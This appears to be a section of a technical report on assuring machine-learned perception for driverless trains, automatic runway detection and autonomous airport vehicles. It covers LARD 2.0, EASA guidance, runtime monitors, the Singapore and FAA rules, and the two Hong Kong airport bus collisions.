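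Other countries are also moving towards driverless service. In February 2026, Stadler (2026) and its partners announced an order for 226 fully automated trains for Copenhagen's S-Bane, an open network. The order does not show that an authority has accepted a learned detector. In Czechia, the rail technology company AŽD reports that its autonomous train EDITA carried passengers for more than 3,000 km on an open line between April and October 2025, with no software or control faults. It stopped only for real obstacles, including sheep, a hare and a doe. CzechTrade's *Czechia launches Europe's first driverless passenger train* gives 2031 as the target for the first driverless Czech service.

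If EDITA made no needless stops in 3,000 km, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of needless stops is one per 1,000 km. Its miss rate is much less certain, because the precision of that estimate depends on how many obstacles it encountered. Even 300 successful stops for animals would not show how it responds to a rock.

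## Runway detection for automatic landing

European rail standards do not yet explain how to assure a learned detector, but the European aviation regulator has published detailed guidance on what the data must show. Camera-based landing suits that guidance well because the network only has to find runways, and a few numbers describe the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

*LARD 2.0* describes a common three-stage design. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second network finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a geometric calculation like the one for satellites gives the aircraft's position and orientation. If the detector misses the runway or picks the wrong one, the later stages have no correct input.

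### The LARD datasets

The first Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD) dataset appeared in 2023. It combined images from Google Earth Studio with a smaller set of labelled images from real landing videos. It covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

*LARD 2.0*, by a team that includes Airbus and Thales, started from the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough satellite images. These have about 980 runways, counting each landing direction separately. For each runway, a program picked 30 random aircraft positions, and five tools turned them into images: Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS, Bing Maps and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. About 110,000 images remained after the team removed faulty ones.

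The program labels the images automatically from the coordinates of the runway corners. The coordinates in a public database were often wrong by several metres, so the team measured them again for each tool. It also discarded runways whose markings were missing or badly degraded in the images. This makes the labels more reliable, but the test set probably contains few runways with worn paint.

The operational design domain (ODD) is mainly a cone of permitted aircraft positions in front of the runway threshold, the line where the landing area begins.

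| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance before the threshold | 6,000 m to 280 m |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | up to 3° either way |
| Glide angle | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −15° to +5° |
| Roll (wings tilted) | up to 30° far out, 10° in the last 2,500 m |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 24° far out, 18.5° in the last 2,500 m |

A sideways angle of 3° corresponds to 314 m at the far end of the cone and 15 m at the near end. On a normal 3° glide path, an aircraft 280 m before the threshold is still about 31 m above the ground, so the domain does not include the touchdown. The domain also covers only good weather, because some of the tools cannot produce night or bad-weather images. Automatic landing is most useful in poor visibility, and those conditions need separate tests.

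### Detection scores at unfamiliar airports

Unlike the Linz apron data, LARD 2.0 tests detectors only at airports that were absent from training. A detector trained on runways inside the approach cone had an average precision of 0.967 when a predicted box needed an overlap of 0.5 with the true box to count as correct, and 0.697 when averaged over stricter thresholds.

Much of this difference may come from the small size of distant runways. In these images, a runway 45 m wide and 3 km long fills about 7 by 16 pixels from 6 km away. Shifting the detector's box sideways by one pixel reduces the overlap to 0.75, and shifting it by two reduces it to 0.56. Such a shift does little harm if the second stage looks at a slightly larger area, so the score of 0.967 is more relevant to landing. Neither score gives the miss rate at a fixed threshold.

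The test set also contains 8,178 labelled runways just outside the domain, where at least one parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. The detector found 57% of them, although it had never trained on such cases. A second detector, trained with these cases included, found 95%, but its AP inside the domain was 0.870, compared with 0.967 for the first. The AP was lower because the second detector drew boxes around runways outside the cone, which the standard score counts as false detections.

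Whether those boxes are errors depends on how they are used. At an airport with parallel runways, a box around the neighbouring runway correctly detects a runway but marks the wrong place to land. LARD 2.0 introduces an extended score that counts whichever outside runways give the detector its best result. On this score, the two detectors almost tie, at 0.965 and 0.969. The score is useful for comparing detectors near the edge of the domain, but an assessor should not use it as evidence that a detector picks the right runway.

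A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, one of the five image sources, did well on X-Plane images of new airports but poorly on images from the other four tools. The positions and airports were largely the same across the tools, so differences in how they draw runways and their surroundings can be enough to spoil detection. Training on all five gave the best average result.

This suggests that detection may also be less reliable with real cameras, whose images differ from those of all five tools in glare, haze and dirt on the lens. Variety in the training images helps, as it did for satellites, but LARD 2.0 reports no scores on real images. The real landing videos in the 2023 dataset, which include ordinary and difficult cases, would be an obvious next test.

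### What the European regulator asks of the data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper introduces "learning assurance", planned activities meant to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well enough on new data.

Applicants first describe the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. Under the definition quoted in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), this means listing the operating parameters with their ranges, distributions and the dependencies between them. In the LARD cone, for example, the permitted roll shrinks as the aircraft gets closer to the runway.

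LARD 2.0 samples aircraft positions evenly across the permitted ranges, whereas most airliners stay close to the centreline and a 3° glide path. Scores on the dataset therefore give unusual positions more weight than they would have in service. Reweighting can correct this but requires records of real approaches.

EASA also expects the test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" (quoted in Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*). Completeness means that no relevant part of the domain is empty. Representativeness means that conditions appear about as often as in service. The two can conflict, since a representative set of 10,000 landings may contain only a handful in low sun with a strong crosswind. A developer can add rare conditions for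 completeness, then reweight the data to reflect how often those conditions occur in service.

Another objective asks for a bound on the generalisation error, which is the difference between a model's performance on known data and on new data. The bound for adapting from one place to another, discussed earlier, is far too loose for this. A separate test set gives a simpler one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

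true error rate ≤ test error rate + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

where n is the number of independent test cases. With 10,000 cases and δ = 5%, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. But pictures of the same runway are not independent. If each of LARD 2.0's roughly 130 test airports counts as one case, the margin grows to 10.7 points. The formula also requires a random sample of the conditions in service, which generated images are not.

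EASA limits how much can depend on a learned component. Aviation engineers grade components from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. For now, EASA accepts learned components of the type used for runway detection only if they contain no parts at levels A or B. A network that guided a landing by itself would probably be graded A or B, but one that gave the pilot an additional check might not be.

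### The rules in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still far from final. EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not issued its replies in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

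In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of the concept paper. EASA says the draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations where the human is remote or absent, which would include a landing without a pilot on board. Comments closed on 12 August.

The industry is writing its own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which would give developers a common process for building and certifying aircraft systems with machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) traces the joint committee to 2019 and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* has since listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and some supporting documents are due in mid-2027. The standard builds partly on the method in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based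 Aeronautical Products* (2023), which sorts data into categories such as normal cases, edge cases and outliers and works out how each could affect the aircraft system.

None of these documents contains a standard procedure for proving that test data are complete. Stefani and colleagues point out that EASA's guidance leaves the method open. In an earlier report, EASA and the company Collins Aerospace suggested dividing the domain into smaller parts and checking that each contains enough examples. In their own demonstration, they used only two parameters, mission pattern and environment, and checked the result by eye.

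### Why combinations grow out of reach

Dividing the domain works well for two parameters. The table applies it to runway detection, with made-up but fairly coarse divisions.

| Parameters included | Ranges for each new parameter | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, sideways angle, glide angle | 10, 6, 6 | 360 |
| Also pitch, roll and yaw | 5, 5, 5 | 45,000 |
| Also height of the sun and visibility | 6, 5 | 1.35 million |
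| Also runway surface, runway lights and wear of markings | 4, 3, 3 | 48.6 million |

LARD 2.0 has about 29,400 different aircraft positions, most of them shown in images from several tools. Even if each position were equally likely to fall in any of the 45,000 combinations in the second row, about half of the combinations would be empty. All 110,000 images could fill at most 0.2% of the combinations in the last row.

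One image per combination is also a very low standard. Supporting a 1% miss rate takes 300 images per combination, which would bring the last row to 14.6 billion images.

Stefani and colleagues propose a way to shorten the list. Engineers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation. They then remove combinations that are physically impossible or cannot be dangerous, divide what remains into ranges, and check that every combination contains recorded test scenarios. They generate new scenarios for any empty combinations and repeat the check.

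This method was tried on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. If a collision could happen only seconds from now, an aircraft far above or below is no threat, so engineers can remove combinations of a short time to collision and a large vertical distance. The method cut the number of combinations by about 60%, but adding a single parameter with three ranges would more than cancel that reduction. In the runway example, the same percentage cut would leave 19 million combinations.

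Runway detection is also less suited to such cuts. The laws of motion determine which aircraft can collide, but no law shows that a wet runway in low sun is harmless to a neural network. Stefani and colleagues also leave out parameters that are categories with no natural order, such as the style of the runway markings. They stress that having data for a combination does not show that the system behaves correctly there.

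A developer can cover every pair of ranges instead of every full combination. For all eleven parameters in the table, this takes at least 60 images and probably not many more than 100. Such a set would include a wet runway in low sun, but perhaps not a wet runway in low sun with worn markings. It is a sensible minimum for finding problems, but it falls far short of the completeness that EASA describes.

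### A monitor for flight conditions

If tests cannot cover every condition, a runtime monitor can check that the aircraft stays within the tested ones. EASA's guidance includes such monitoring among its objectives. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested the idea on a related landing problem, in which a camera would check that nobody is standing on a vertiport, a small landing pad for future air taxis.

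A six-rotor drone replaced the air taxi, and mannequins replaced people. A small neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people. One monitor checked that the drone was at an altitude of 20 to 50 m, moving at no more than 10 m/s, with its camera within 10° of vertical, and inside a marked area. Another compared four properties of each image, including its brightness and the amount of visible edges, with those of the training images. The software accepted the detector's output only when both checks passed.

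The team made twelve flights in October 2022, some deliberately outside the limits, and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images.

| Images | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 | 49% |
| Within the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 | 13% |

The limits clearly separate conditions where the detector works from those where it works badly. The size of the improvement is less informative because it depends on which flights the team chose. Two flights had the camera tilted by 45° and one was at 80 m, well above the limit. More flights like these would have increased the measured improvement without any change to the detector.

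The remaining miss rate of 13% matters more for safety, because the monitor raises no alarm in those cases. Torens and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds and look again, at up to 15 images per second. If misses were independent, the detector would overlook the same person in five images in a row only about four times in 100,000. But a person in grey clothes on grey concrete looks much the same in every image, so the detector could miss such a person in all five close to 13% of the time.

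On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The altitude, speed and camera angle were within their limits, so the first monitor did not detect a problem. Brightness, saturation and contrast were also normal. Only the measure of visible edges revealed the blur. It was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the flights within the limits. If the team had not thought to measure edges, the blurred images would have gone undetected.

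Neither monitor measures rain or checks whether the people on the ground resemble those in the training data. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot during the tests. The design relies on a pilot who sees the image and a warning light, so an aircraft with no pilot would need another fallback.

### Checking the answer against the runway's shape

A monitor can also check the network's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that relies on the runway's known dimensions. The network estimates where the runway's four corners are in the image and how uncertain each estimate is. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four estimates, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares these positions with the network's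 estimates. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find a faulty signal.

Four corners give eight numbers, two for each corner. The aircraft's position and orientation take up six, which leaves two for the check. If the network's uncertainties are right, the total squared mismatch, measured in standard deviations, exceeds a threshold t with probability

e^(−t/2)

A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 images therefore needs a threshold of 13.8. An approach from 6 km to 280 m takes about 80 seconds at 70 m/s, so at 30 images per second this threshold would produce about 2.4 false alarms per landing if the errors in successive images were independent. Reducing that to one false alarm in 1,000 landings would require a threshold of about 29. The software would then accept mismatches of up to 5.4 standard deviations, or roughly five pixels at the network's typical uncertainty.

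On LARD images, the best version located the runway corners with an average error of half a pixel. To test the check, Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway by 184 m, imitating a mistake they had seen the network make. The runway could not have that shape from any aircraft position, and the check clearly separated these cases from normal ones.

The check works less well when the corner errors are correlated. If all four corners shift together, a different aircraft position may fit them exactly, with zero mismatch. In the worst case, the network would find the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, and the check would accept a position that leads the aircraft to the wrong runway. Comparing the result with satellite navigation would catch this error, as long as the two sources do not fail together.

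The uncertainties are reliable only on familiar images. Valentin and colleagues found them slightly too small even on those images and suggest increasing them by about 20%. They also split the LARD training images at random, so the same runway could appear in both the training and validation sets. They say the method still needs testing on real images.

### Safety nets

One design goes further and corrects every known error of a network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to collision avoidance, where a large table lists the best advice for each situation. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

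Since the correct table is available, engineers can run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table, called the safety net. In flight, the software checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the original entries. With the small table added, the system was correct for every entry and took up almost a thousand times less space than the original for horizontal advice, and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

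The guarantee comes from checking every listed situation, so it does not cover the heights and speeds between the listed values, at which real aircraft also fly. An earlier version of the method proved its results for continuous ranges, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Neither version checks the inputs, so if a camera misjudges the other aircraft's position, the safety net returns advice that is correct for the misjudged position rather than the actual one.

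A detector that uses camera images cannot have a safety net of this kind, because nobody can list all possible images with their correct answers. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^241 possible versions. An airline could instead list the runways in its network, test the detector on recorded approaches to each one, and block its use wherever it failed. That would exclude runways where the detector is known to fail, but it could still fail under snow at a runway where it passed in June.

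### Deriving the operating conditions from data

All of these monitors depend on a person's choice of parameters and limits. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to derive the ODD from recorded operations instead. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude, speed and distance, becomes the centre of a small hill. Its height a_i is close to 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 farther away. For a new state x, the method combines the hills:

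affinity(x) = 1 − (1 − a_1(x)) × (1 − a_2(x)) × …

Two nearby records that each contribute 0.5 give an affinity of 0.75. A new state counts as inside the domain if its affinity is above a threshold. Developers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it excludes a chosen share of normal operation, such as 10%. If they know that certain states are outside the domain, the method reduces how much nearby records contribute to the affinity of those states.

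This method handles dependencies between parameters better than a list of separate ranges. An aircraft may sometimes roll by 25° and may sometimes be 500 m from the runway, but it should never roll that far at that distance. Separate ranges would allow the combination, even though recorded approaches would contain no examples of it. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on collision avoidance data after removing one region from the records. A simple outer boundary around the remaining data wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was also given the removed points as examples of what to exclude.

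More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it rejected 41% of the valid test states for vertical collision avoidance and 54% for horizontal, because the recordings included nothing similar. For a landing monitor, rejecting untested conditions is the safer error, although each rejection may force the pilot to break off an approach.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can be common in the data without being safe. If pilots regularly make steep, fast approaches, the derived domain will include them even if the detector performs badly on them. They also have not tested the method when conditions change between development and service.

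The proposal also solves only half of the problem with lists, because it replaces the limits a person would have chosen but still relies on a person to choose which parameters to record. If the records contain altitude and speed but not whether the runway is wet, the derived domain cannot exclude wet runways. Engineers can look for missing parameters by studying the detector's errors inside the domain. If most of the runways it misses are wet, surface condition belongs on the list. This analysis requires labelled images from real approaches, in more kinds of weather than LARD 2.0 covers.

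## Driverless vehicles at Singapore and Hong Kong airports

Airports that already use driverless vehicles have mostly relied on supervised driving, in which the vehicle works at the airport with a person on board and the operator counts what goes wrong. This tests the whole vehicle at the deployment site and needs no labelled images. Singapore also gives credit for driving done elsewhere, so its rules must specify when experience at one site counts at another.

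*Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025), a circular from the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore (CAAS), covers driverless vehicles in the part of an airport where aircraft move, park and load. The airport operator evaluates and approves each vehicle, and it can follow the circular to show that it complies with Singapore's aviation regulations. Framework 1 is for vehicles with no record of safe operation at other airports or on public roads, and Framework 2 is a shorter programme for vehicles with such a record.

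### Framework 1: 27,500 km without an incident

A new vehicle starts in a closed area. It then drives its designated routes in live traffic, first empty and later with passengers or goods. Two further phases add a remote operator, but someone stays on board.

| Stage | Day | Night | Total | 95% limit on incidents per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial phase, closed area | 700 km | 300 km | 1,000 km | 2.99 |
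| Phase 1, live traffic, empty | 1,750 km | 750 km | 2,500 km | 1.19 |
| Phase 2, live traffic, loaded | 19,250 km | 8,250 km | 27,500 km | 0.109 |
| Phase 3, remote operator, empty | 3,500 km | 1,500 km | 5,000 km | 0.599 |
| Phase 4, remote operator, loaded | 3,500 km | 1,500 km | 5,000 km | 0.599 |

The limits in the last column follow from the distances, by the formula derived earlier for a record without failures. For phase 2,

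−ln(0.05) / 27.5 = 2.996 / 27.5 = 0.109 incidents per 1,000 km

A vehicle that completes the distance without an incident therefore meets the limit automatically. With one incident in 27,500 km, the limit would rise to 0.17, and the vehicle would need about 43,500 km in total to bring it back to 0.109. The pass criteria are stricter, because the vehicle must not contribute to any incident and the safety driver must not intervene to prevent one. A near miss therefore counts against the vehicle if the driver notices it in time to intervene.

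A limit of 0.109 per 1,000 km is one incident in about 9,200 km. That is reassuring for one tractor but less so for a fleet, because 24 tractors each driving 50 km a day would have an incident roughly every eight days at that rate. The true rate may be far lower, but phase 2 alone is not enough to establish this.

CAAS also accepts moving hours in place of distance, counting each hour as 20 km. Phase 2 then takes 1,376 hours. A vehicle that averages only 10 km/h would cover 13,760 km in that time, and its limit would be 0.218 per 1,000 km, twice the figure in the table.

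The table is also based on the assumption that about 30% of the driving is at night. If a night shift raises that share to 50%, Bishop and Povyakalo's method for a changed mix gives a limit of 0.18 per 1,000 km. CAAS requires a vehicle that has only worked by day to go through the relevant phases again before it works at night.

The rain tests are much shorter. During phases 1 and 2, the vehicle drives for 120 minutes in rain of at least 3 mm per five minutes and for 30 minutes in rain of at least 5 mm per five minutes, and it repeats both tests during phases 3 and 4. At 20 km/h, the vehicle covers 10 km in 30 minutes, and 10 km without an incident shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one incident per 3.3 km. Such a test can expose a lidar system that detects every downpour as a solid obstacle, but it provides almost no evidence of how rare collisions in heavy rain will be.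 If not enough rain falls during the trial, the vehicle may still start driverless work in dry weather, with a safety driver on board whenever it is wet.

Some vehicles also do jobs away from the roadways, such as docking with a cargo loader. They complete 5,000 work cycles in each of phases 2, 3 and 4. For a tractor that works beside aircraft, the cycles may be more informative than the kilometres, because it drives most of its distance on roadways, some way from the nearest aircraft. If 5,000 cycles pass without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about one in 1,670 cycles.

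### When experience elsewhere counts

A vehicle qualifies for Framework 2 if the same model and system has operated airside at other airports for at least a year. Its fleet must also have driven at least 46,000 km and completed at least 43,500 work cycles away from the roadways, with no aircraft or vehicle incidents attributable to it. Framework 1 requires 41,000 km in total. With no attributable incidents in 46,000 km, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate at those other airports is 0.065 per 1,000 km, or one per 15,400 km or so.

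For experience on public roads, CAAS requires a year and 100,000 km without an attributable vehicle incident. On distance alone this is the stronger record, with an upper limit on the incident rate of about one per 33,000 km. But it only qualifies the vehicle for a comprehensive safety assessment, which decides whether its functions suit the airside and whether it may enter Framework 2. CAAS is right to give the longer record less weight, because a shuttle that has driven 100,000 km on streets may never have encountered an aircraft under tow.

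Framework 2 then requires checks in a controlled environment, at least 12 continuous weeks of normal work in live traffic, and at least eight more weeks with the remote-control centre involved. It sets no minimum distance for these weeks. One tractor driving 50 km a day would cover 7,000 km in 20 weeks, enough for a limit of 0.43 per 1,000 km. That is about four times the limit from phase 2 of Framework 1, so the argument has to rely mostly on the record from other airports.

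One advantage of setting the length of a trial in calendar time, as Framework 2 does, is that a larger fleet cannot shorten it. Under Framework 1, which uses distance, ten vehicles driving 50 km a day could finish phase 2 in 55 days and encounter only one season's weather.

The record supports that argument only if the new airport is no more dangerous for the vehicle than the old ones. Framework 2 has no entry condition that compares them. The airport operator must consider traffic volume, weather and the complexity of operations when it reviews the proposed routes, but CAAS doesn't ask the operator how confident it is that the old record applies. Doubt about whether the new airport is as safe as the old ones can greatly weaken the old record as evidence, as in Zhao and colleagues' two-city example.

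### What counts as the same system

The 46,000 km counts only if it was driven by the "same AV system", which CAAS defines as the same hardware, software and configuration. Developers may still make identical repairs, calibrate sensors and install updates that leave the core functions unchanged. They may also adapt the vehicle to local traffic rules, road surfaces and weather, and change its "recognition of local visual aids", which presumably means signs and ground markings.

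CAAS does not explain this exception, but without it hardly any vehicle could use Framework 2. Signs, markings and driving rules differ between airports, and a vehicle that ignored a local stop line would be unsafe however long its record. Some of these differences are concept shift. Hong Kong, for example, has changed its airside driving rules so that all vehicles except emergency and recovery vehicles give way to driverless ones, according to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Operationalization of Autonomous Vehicles at the Hong Kong International Airport* (2024). CAAS instead tells driverless vehicles to slow down at junctions without signals and follow the ordinary give-way rules. A driverless vehicle might therefore need to wait for a baggage tractor approaching from the side in Singapore but not in Hong Kong, even if the tractor looks the same.

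Whether the old record still applies after the change depends on how the software works. If a separate program reads ground markings, the developer can replace it without changing the obstacle detector. But many detectors use the same network layers for all their classes. Retraining such a network on Singapore's signs can change how often it misses a person or a tow bar, and the 46,000 km were driven with the old version. A developer could check for such changes by running both versions on the same recordings from the earlier airport and looking for objects that only the old one found. CAAS does not require this comparison.

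A developer who replaces the lidar before applying loses the record from other airports, but changes during the trial are treated more leniently. If the developer fits a different model of sensor, or changes how the software analyses sensor data in a way that affects safety, the vehicle may have to repeat the first phase but none of the others. Under Framework 1, that phase is a closed-area test with a limit of 2.99 incidents per 1,000 km, about 27 times the limit from phase 2. Under Framework 2, the vehicle must meet each requirement at least three times, and three successes in three independent attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

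### No perception benchmark

Neither framework requires a benchmark score, a list of object classes or a maximum miss rate. Framework 1 calls for a test report under ISO 22737:2021, a standard for low-speed automated driving on predefined routes. Framework 2 includes a checklist for the vehicle's detection, driving and manoeuvring. The airport operator works out the detailed test items. CAAS also lists behaviour that the vehicle must demonstrate, such as keeping a set distance from stationary equipment and giving way to aircraft that are taxiing, under tow or being pushed back.

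It is reasonable not to demand a benchmark score, because an applicant would find little suitable public data apart from the Linz images, and a score on road data would not carry over to an apron. Driving at the airport also tests the brakes, the maps and the remote operators, which a set of images cannot test.

But the vehicle seldom encounters the objects that matter most, and total distance does not show this. If a tow bar lay in the tractor's lane once every 5,500 km, Phase 2 would include about five such encounters. Even if the tractor stopped for all five, its true miss rate could still be 45%. Failing to detect a tow bar just beside the lane would not count as an incident.

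The operator could count such misses during the trial. CAAS already requires external front and rear cameras and at least 30 days' storage of the recorded data. Reviewers could label tow bars, chocks, hoses and crouching workers in the footage and compare the labels with the vehicle's detections. But the operator would have to save more perception data than CAAS requires, which is only the period from 90 seconds before an accident to 30 seconds after it. For a class that rarely appears in the footage, staged tests could supply the rest of the 300 encounters needed to support a 1% miss rate.

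### The United States allows testing only

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no comparable distances because it has not approved routine driverless operation. The FAA's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) Technology on Airports* (CertAlert 24-02, February 2024) stated that the agency had not authorised driverless vehicles for airside use at certificated or federally obligated airports. The agency supported tests in a "controlled environment" and regarded remote areas as safer for them than runways, taxiways and aprons.

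The FAA gave more detail in Bulletin 25-02, *Testing and Demonstrating Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) at Federally Obligated Airports* (May 2025). The agency now counts aprons and gate areas as controlled environments, but still excludes active runways and taxiways and the safety areas around them. When a vehicle operates near moving aircraft or uninvolved staff, a trained person should be in or near it and able to take control at any time.

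This is less restrictive than it sounds because, under a footnote, everyday work such as towing baggage still counts as testing if a human can take back control instantly. A US airport could therefore run a driverless tractor every day as a test. The FAA supplies a checklist of 25 safety considerations, such as driver training, emergency stops, radio licences and insurance. It contains no detection test, minimum distance or incident limit, and no rule for how a record at one airport should count at another.

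In February 2026, the FAA's web page *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems on Airports* still described standards as the aim of continuing research and listed no later guidance. FAA representatives attended a 2026 demonstration of a driverless baggage vehicle at Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky airport, according to Airport World's *Autonomous times* (2026). Watching a vehicle avoid obstacles on a defined route helps a regulator understand it, but a few successful runs provide little evidence of how often it fails to detect obstacles.

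### Driverless service at Changi, Hong Kong and Tallinn

Singapore's Changi Airport put two driverless baggage tractors, made by the Chinese company Uisee, into service on 20 January 2026. The Straits Times' *Changi Airport deploys AVs as driverless baggage tractors between T1 and T4* (2026) describes a 7 km route between Terminals 1 and 4, on which each tractor can pull up to four containers. The tractors carried a safety driver until November 2025 and had covered about 20,000 km without a safety incident by the launch. If all of that distance is representative of the route, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about one per 6,700 km.

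News reports do not name the framework that Changi used. The trial began in 2023, two years before the current circular, and its 20,000 km would not meet Framework 1's current requirement for phase 2 alone, unless the tractors qualified by hours instead. Framework 2 would fit the distance better, since Uisee already had vehicles at other airports.

One remote operator watches both tractors. A tractor drives around an obstacle if it calculates that there is enough room, and otherwise stops and sends an alert. The operator can trigger an emergency stop but cannot steer, because the airport considers remote steering a cybersecurity risk. A colleague on site may therefore have to clear the obstacle. Near moving aircraft, this arrangement would probably not satisfy the FAA's guidance, which calls for someone close by who can take over.

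According to CNA's *Changi Airport deploys driverless tractors for baggage transfer after successful trials*, the airport also painted markings for autonomous vehicle zones and labelled the tractors clearly. These measures make other drivers more predictable, so Changi's record would not transfer fully to an airport without them.

Hong Kong's airport has much more experience, with over 70 driverless vehicles that had together covered more than three million km by early 2026, according to Airport World's *Efficiency driver* (2026). More than 56 are baggage and cargo tractors, eight are patrol cars and six are staff buses. The airport developed them with Uisee. Each tractor carries a 32-beam lidar, satellite positioning, a bumper sensor and cameras that monitor the trailers.

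A lidar of this kind can still miss low objects. If its 32 beams are spread evenly over a vertical angle of 40°, neighbouring beams are about 23 cm apart at 10 m. A tow bar on the ground can lie between two beams until the tractor gets closer. The real spacing depends on the lidar model, and a test with objects on the apron would reveal this kind of detail.

Hong Kong's Civil Aviation Department approved the fleet in steps. The first tractors worked on a dedicated road in 2019, cargo tractors began using a tunnel in 2022, and tractors began to enter aircraft stands in 2023. No international standard was available, so the department and the airport agreed on criteria for positioning, obstacle detection, reactions and resilience. On-site trials covered day, night and different weather, and the airport gradually reduced the number of people on board. The department's account gives no distances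 or miss rates, so outsiders cannot compare these trials with Singapore's.

In August 2026, Estonian regulators authorised the shuttles that carry maintenance staff at Tallinn Airport to run without an onboard safety operator. Each shuttle still has its own remote supervisor. AviationPros reports that the service covers about 1,000 km a week. At that rate, it would take about half a year to match the distance in phase 2 of Framework 1. The developer, Auve Tech, gives an autonomy rate of 99.9%. If that refers to distance, people drive about 1 km a week, but the rate does not measure how often they take over.

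### The collision between two buses

On 22 June 2025, two empty driverless staff buses collided at a T-junction in the restricted area of Hong Kong's airport. TVB's *Airport driverless bus service suspended after collision* names Uisee as the maker. The bus on the main road had paused for more than three seconds. According to the airport's explanation in The Standard, the bus on the side road treated it as stationary and moved forward. Both buses braked and came almost to a stop, 0.3 seconds apart, but touched at 2.2 km/h, causing superficial damage.

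Soon after the collision, an engineer interviewed in RTHK's *Autonomous bus runs partially resume after collision* (2025) said possible causes included faulty or misread sensors, errors in applying right-of-way rules and a breakdown in communication. The airport's later explanation suggests the sensors were not at fault, because the bus on the side road had apparently detected the other bus but misjudged its next move. The airport planned to lower approach speeds at junctions, allow more time for braking and improve communication between vehicles, none of which would improve a bus's ability to detect objects.

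A detection benchmark would have counted a box around the paused bus as correct, so the relevant evidence would be a test of prediction. Testers could collect sequences in which a vehicle stops at a junction, have the software predict whether it will stay there, and count how often it wrongly predicts that the vehicle will stay. The pauses would need to vary in length, because a system that handles a one-second pause may fail after three seconds.

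Supervised driving could also have revealed the problem, but such meetings are rare. Suppose two buses independently pass a junction four times an hour each, and a conflict can arise only if they arrive within five seconds of each other. They would meet this way about once every 22 hours. If the two buses together completed the 1,376 hours of Singapore's phase 2, they would meet about 31 times. From 31 meetings without a collision, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a collision is below about 9% per meeting. They could stage 300 meetings in a closed area within a few days.

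The fleet's long record offered little protection here. Driverless vehicles had covered about 2.3 million km at the airport by then (Chiu, *CE*, 2025), but most were tractors. A lawmaker quoted by The Standard said the buses were on a newly planned route where testing had begun only about six months earlier. A new junction can bring a new mix of situations, even at the same airport and with vehicles from the same maker.

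### The bus that an officer restarted

In the second collision, on 19 August 2025, detection worked at first. Mok reports in *Driverless shuttle bus hits tow tractor in second Hong Kong airport collision* that an aircraft tow tractor stood at its designated stand with its rear end sticking out into the driving lane. An empty staff bus detected it, stopped because passing it would have meant crossing into the opposite lane, and alerted the control centre. A duty officer then mistakenly told the bus to continue, and it hit the tractor. Nobody was hurt.

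The published account does not explain why the bus did not stop again. The officer's command may have switched off the bus's response to the obstacle. Or the bus may have kept checking for obstacles and wrongly calculated that it had room to pass, in which case perception was part of the cause.

Average precision would be a poor guide to such an error. Suppose the tow tractor is 8 m long and its last 0.5 m is in the lane. A detector that draws the box 0.5 m too short misses the part that the bus would hit, but the box still overlaps the true one by 7.5/8 = 0.94 and counts as correct even at a strict threshold of 0.9. For a vehicle that passes close to parked equipment, a developer should measure how far an object's reported edge is from its real edge, and how often that error exceeds the clearance that the vehicle allows. Changi's tractors need the same measurements because they determine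 automatically whether there is room to go around an obstacle.

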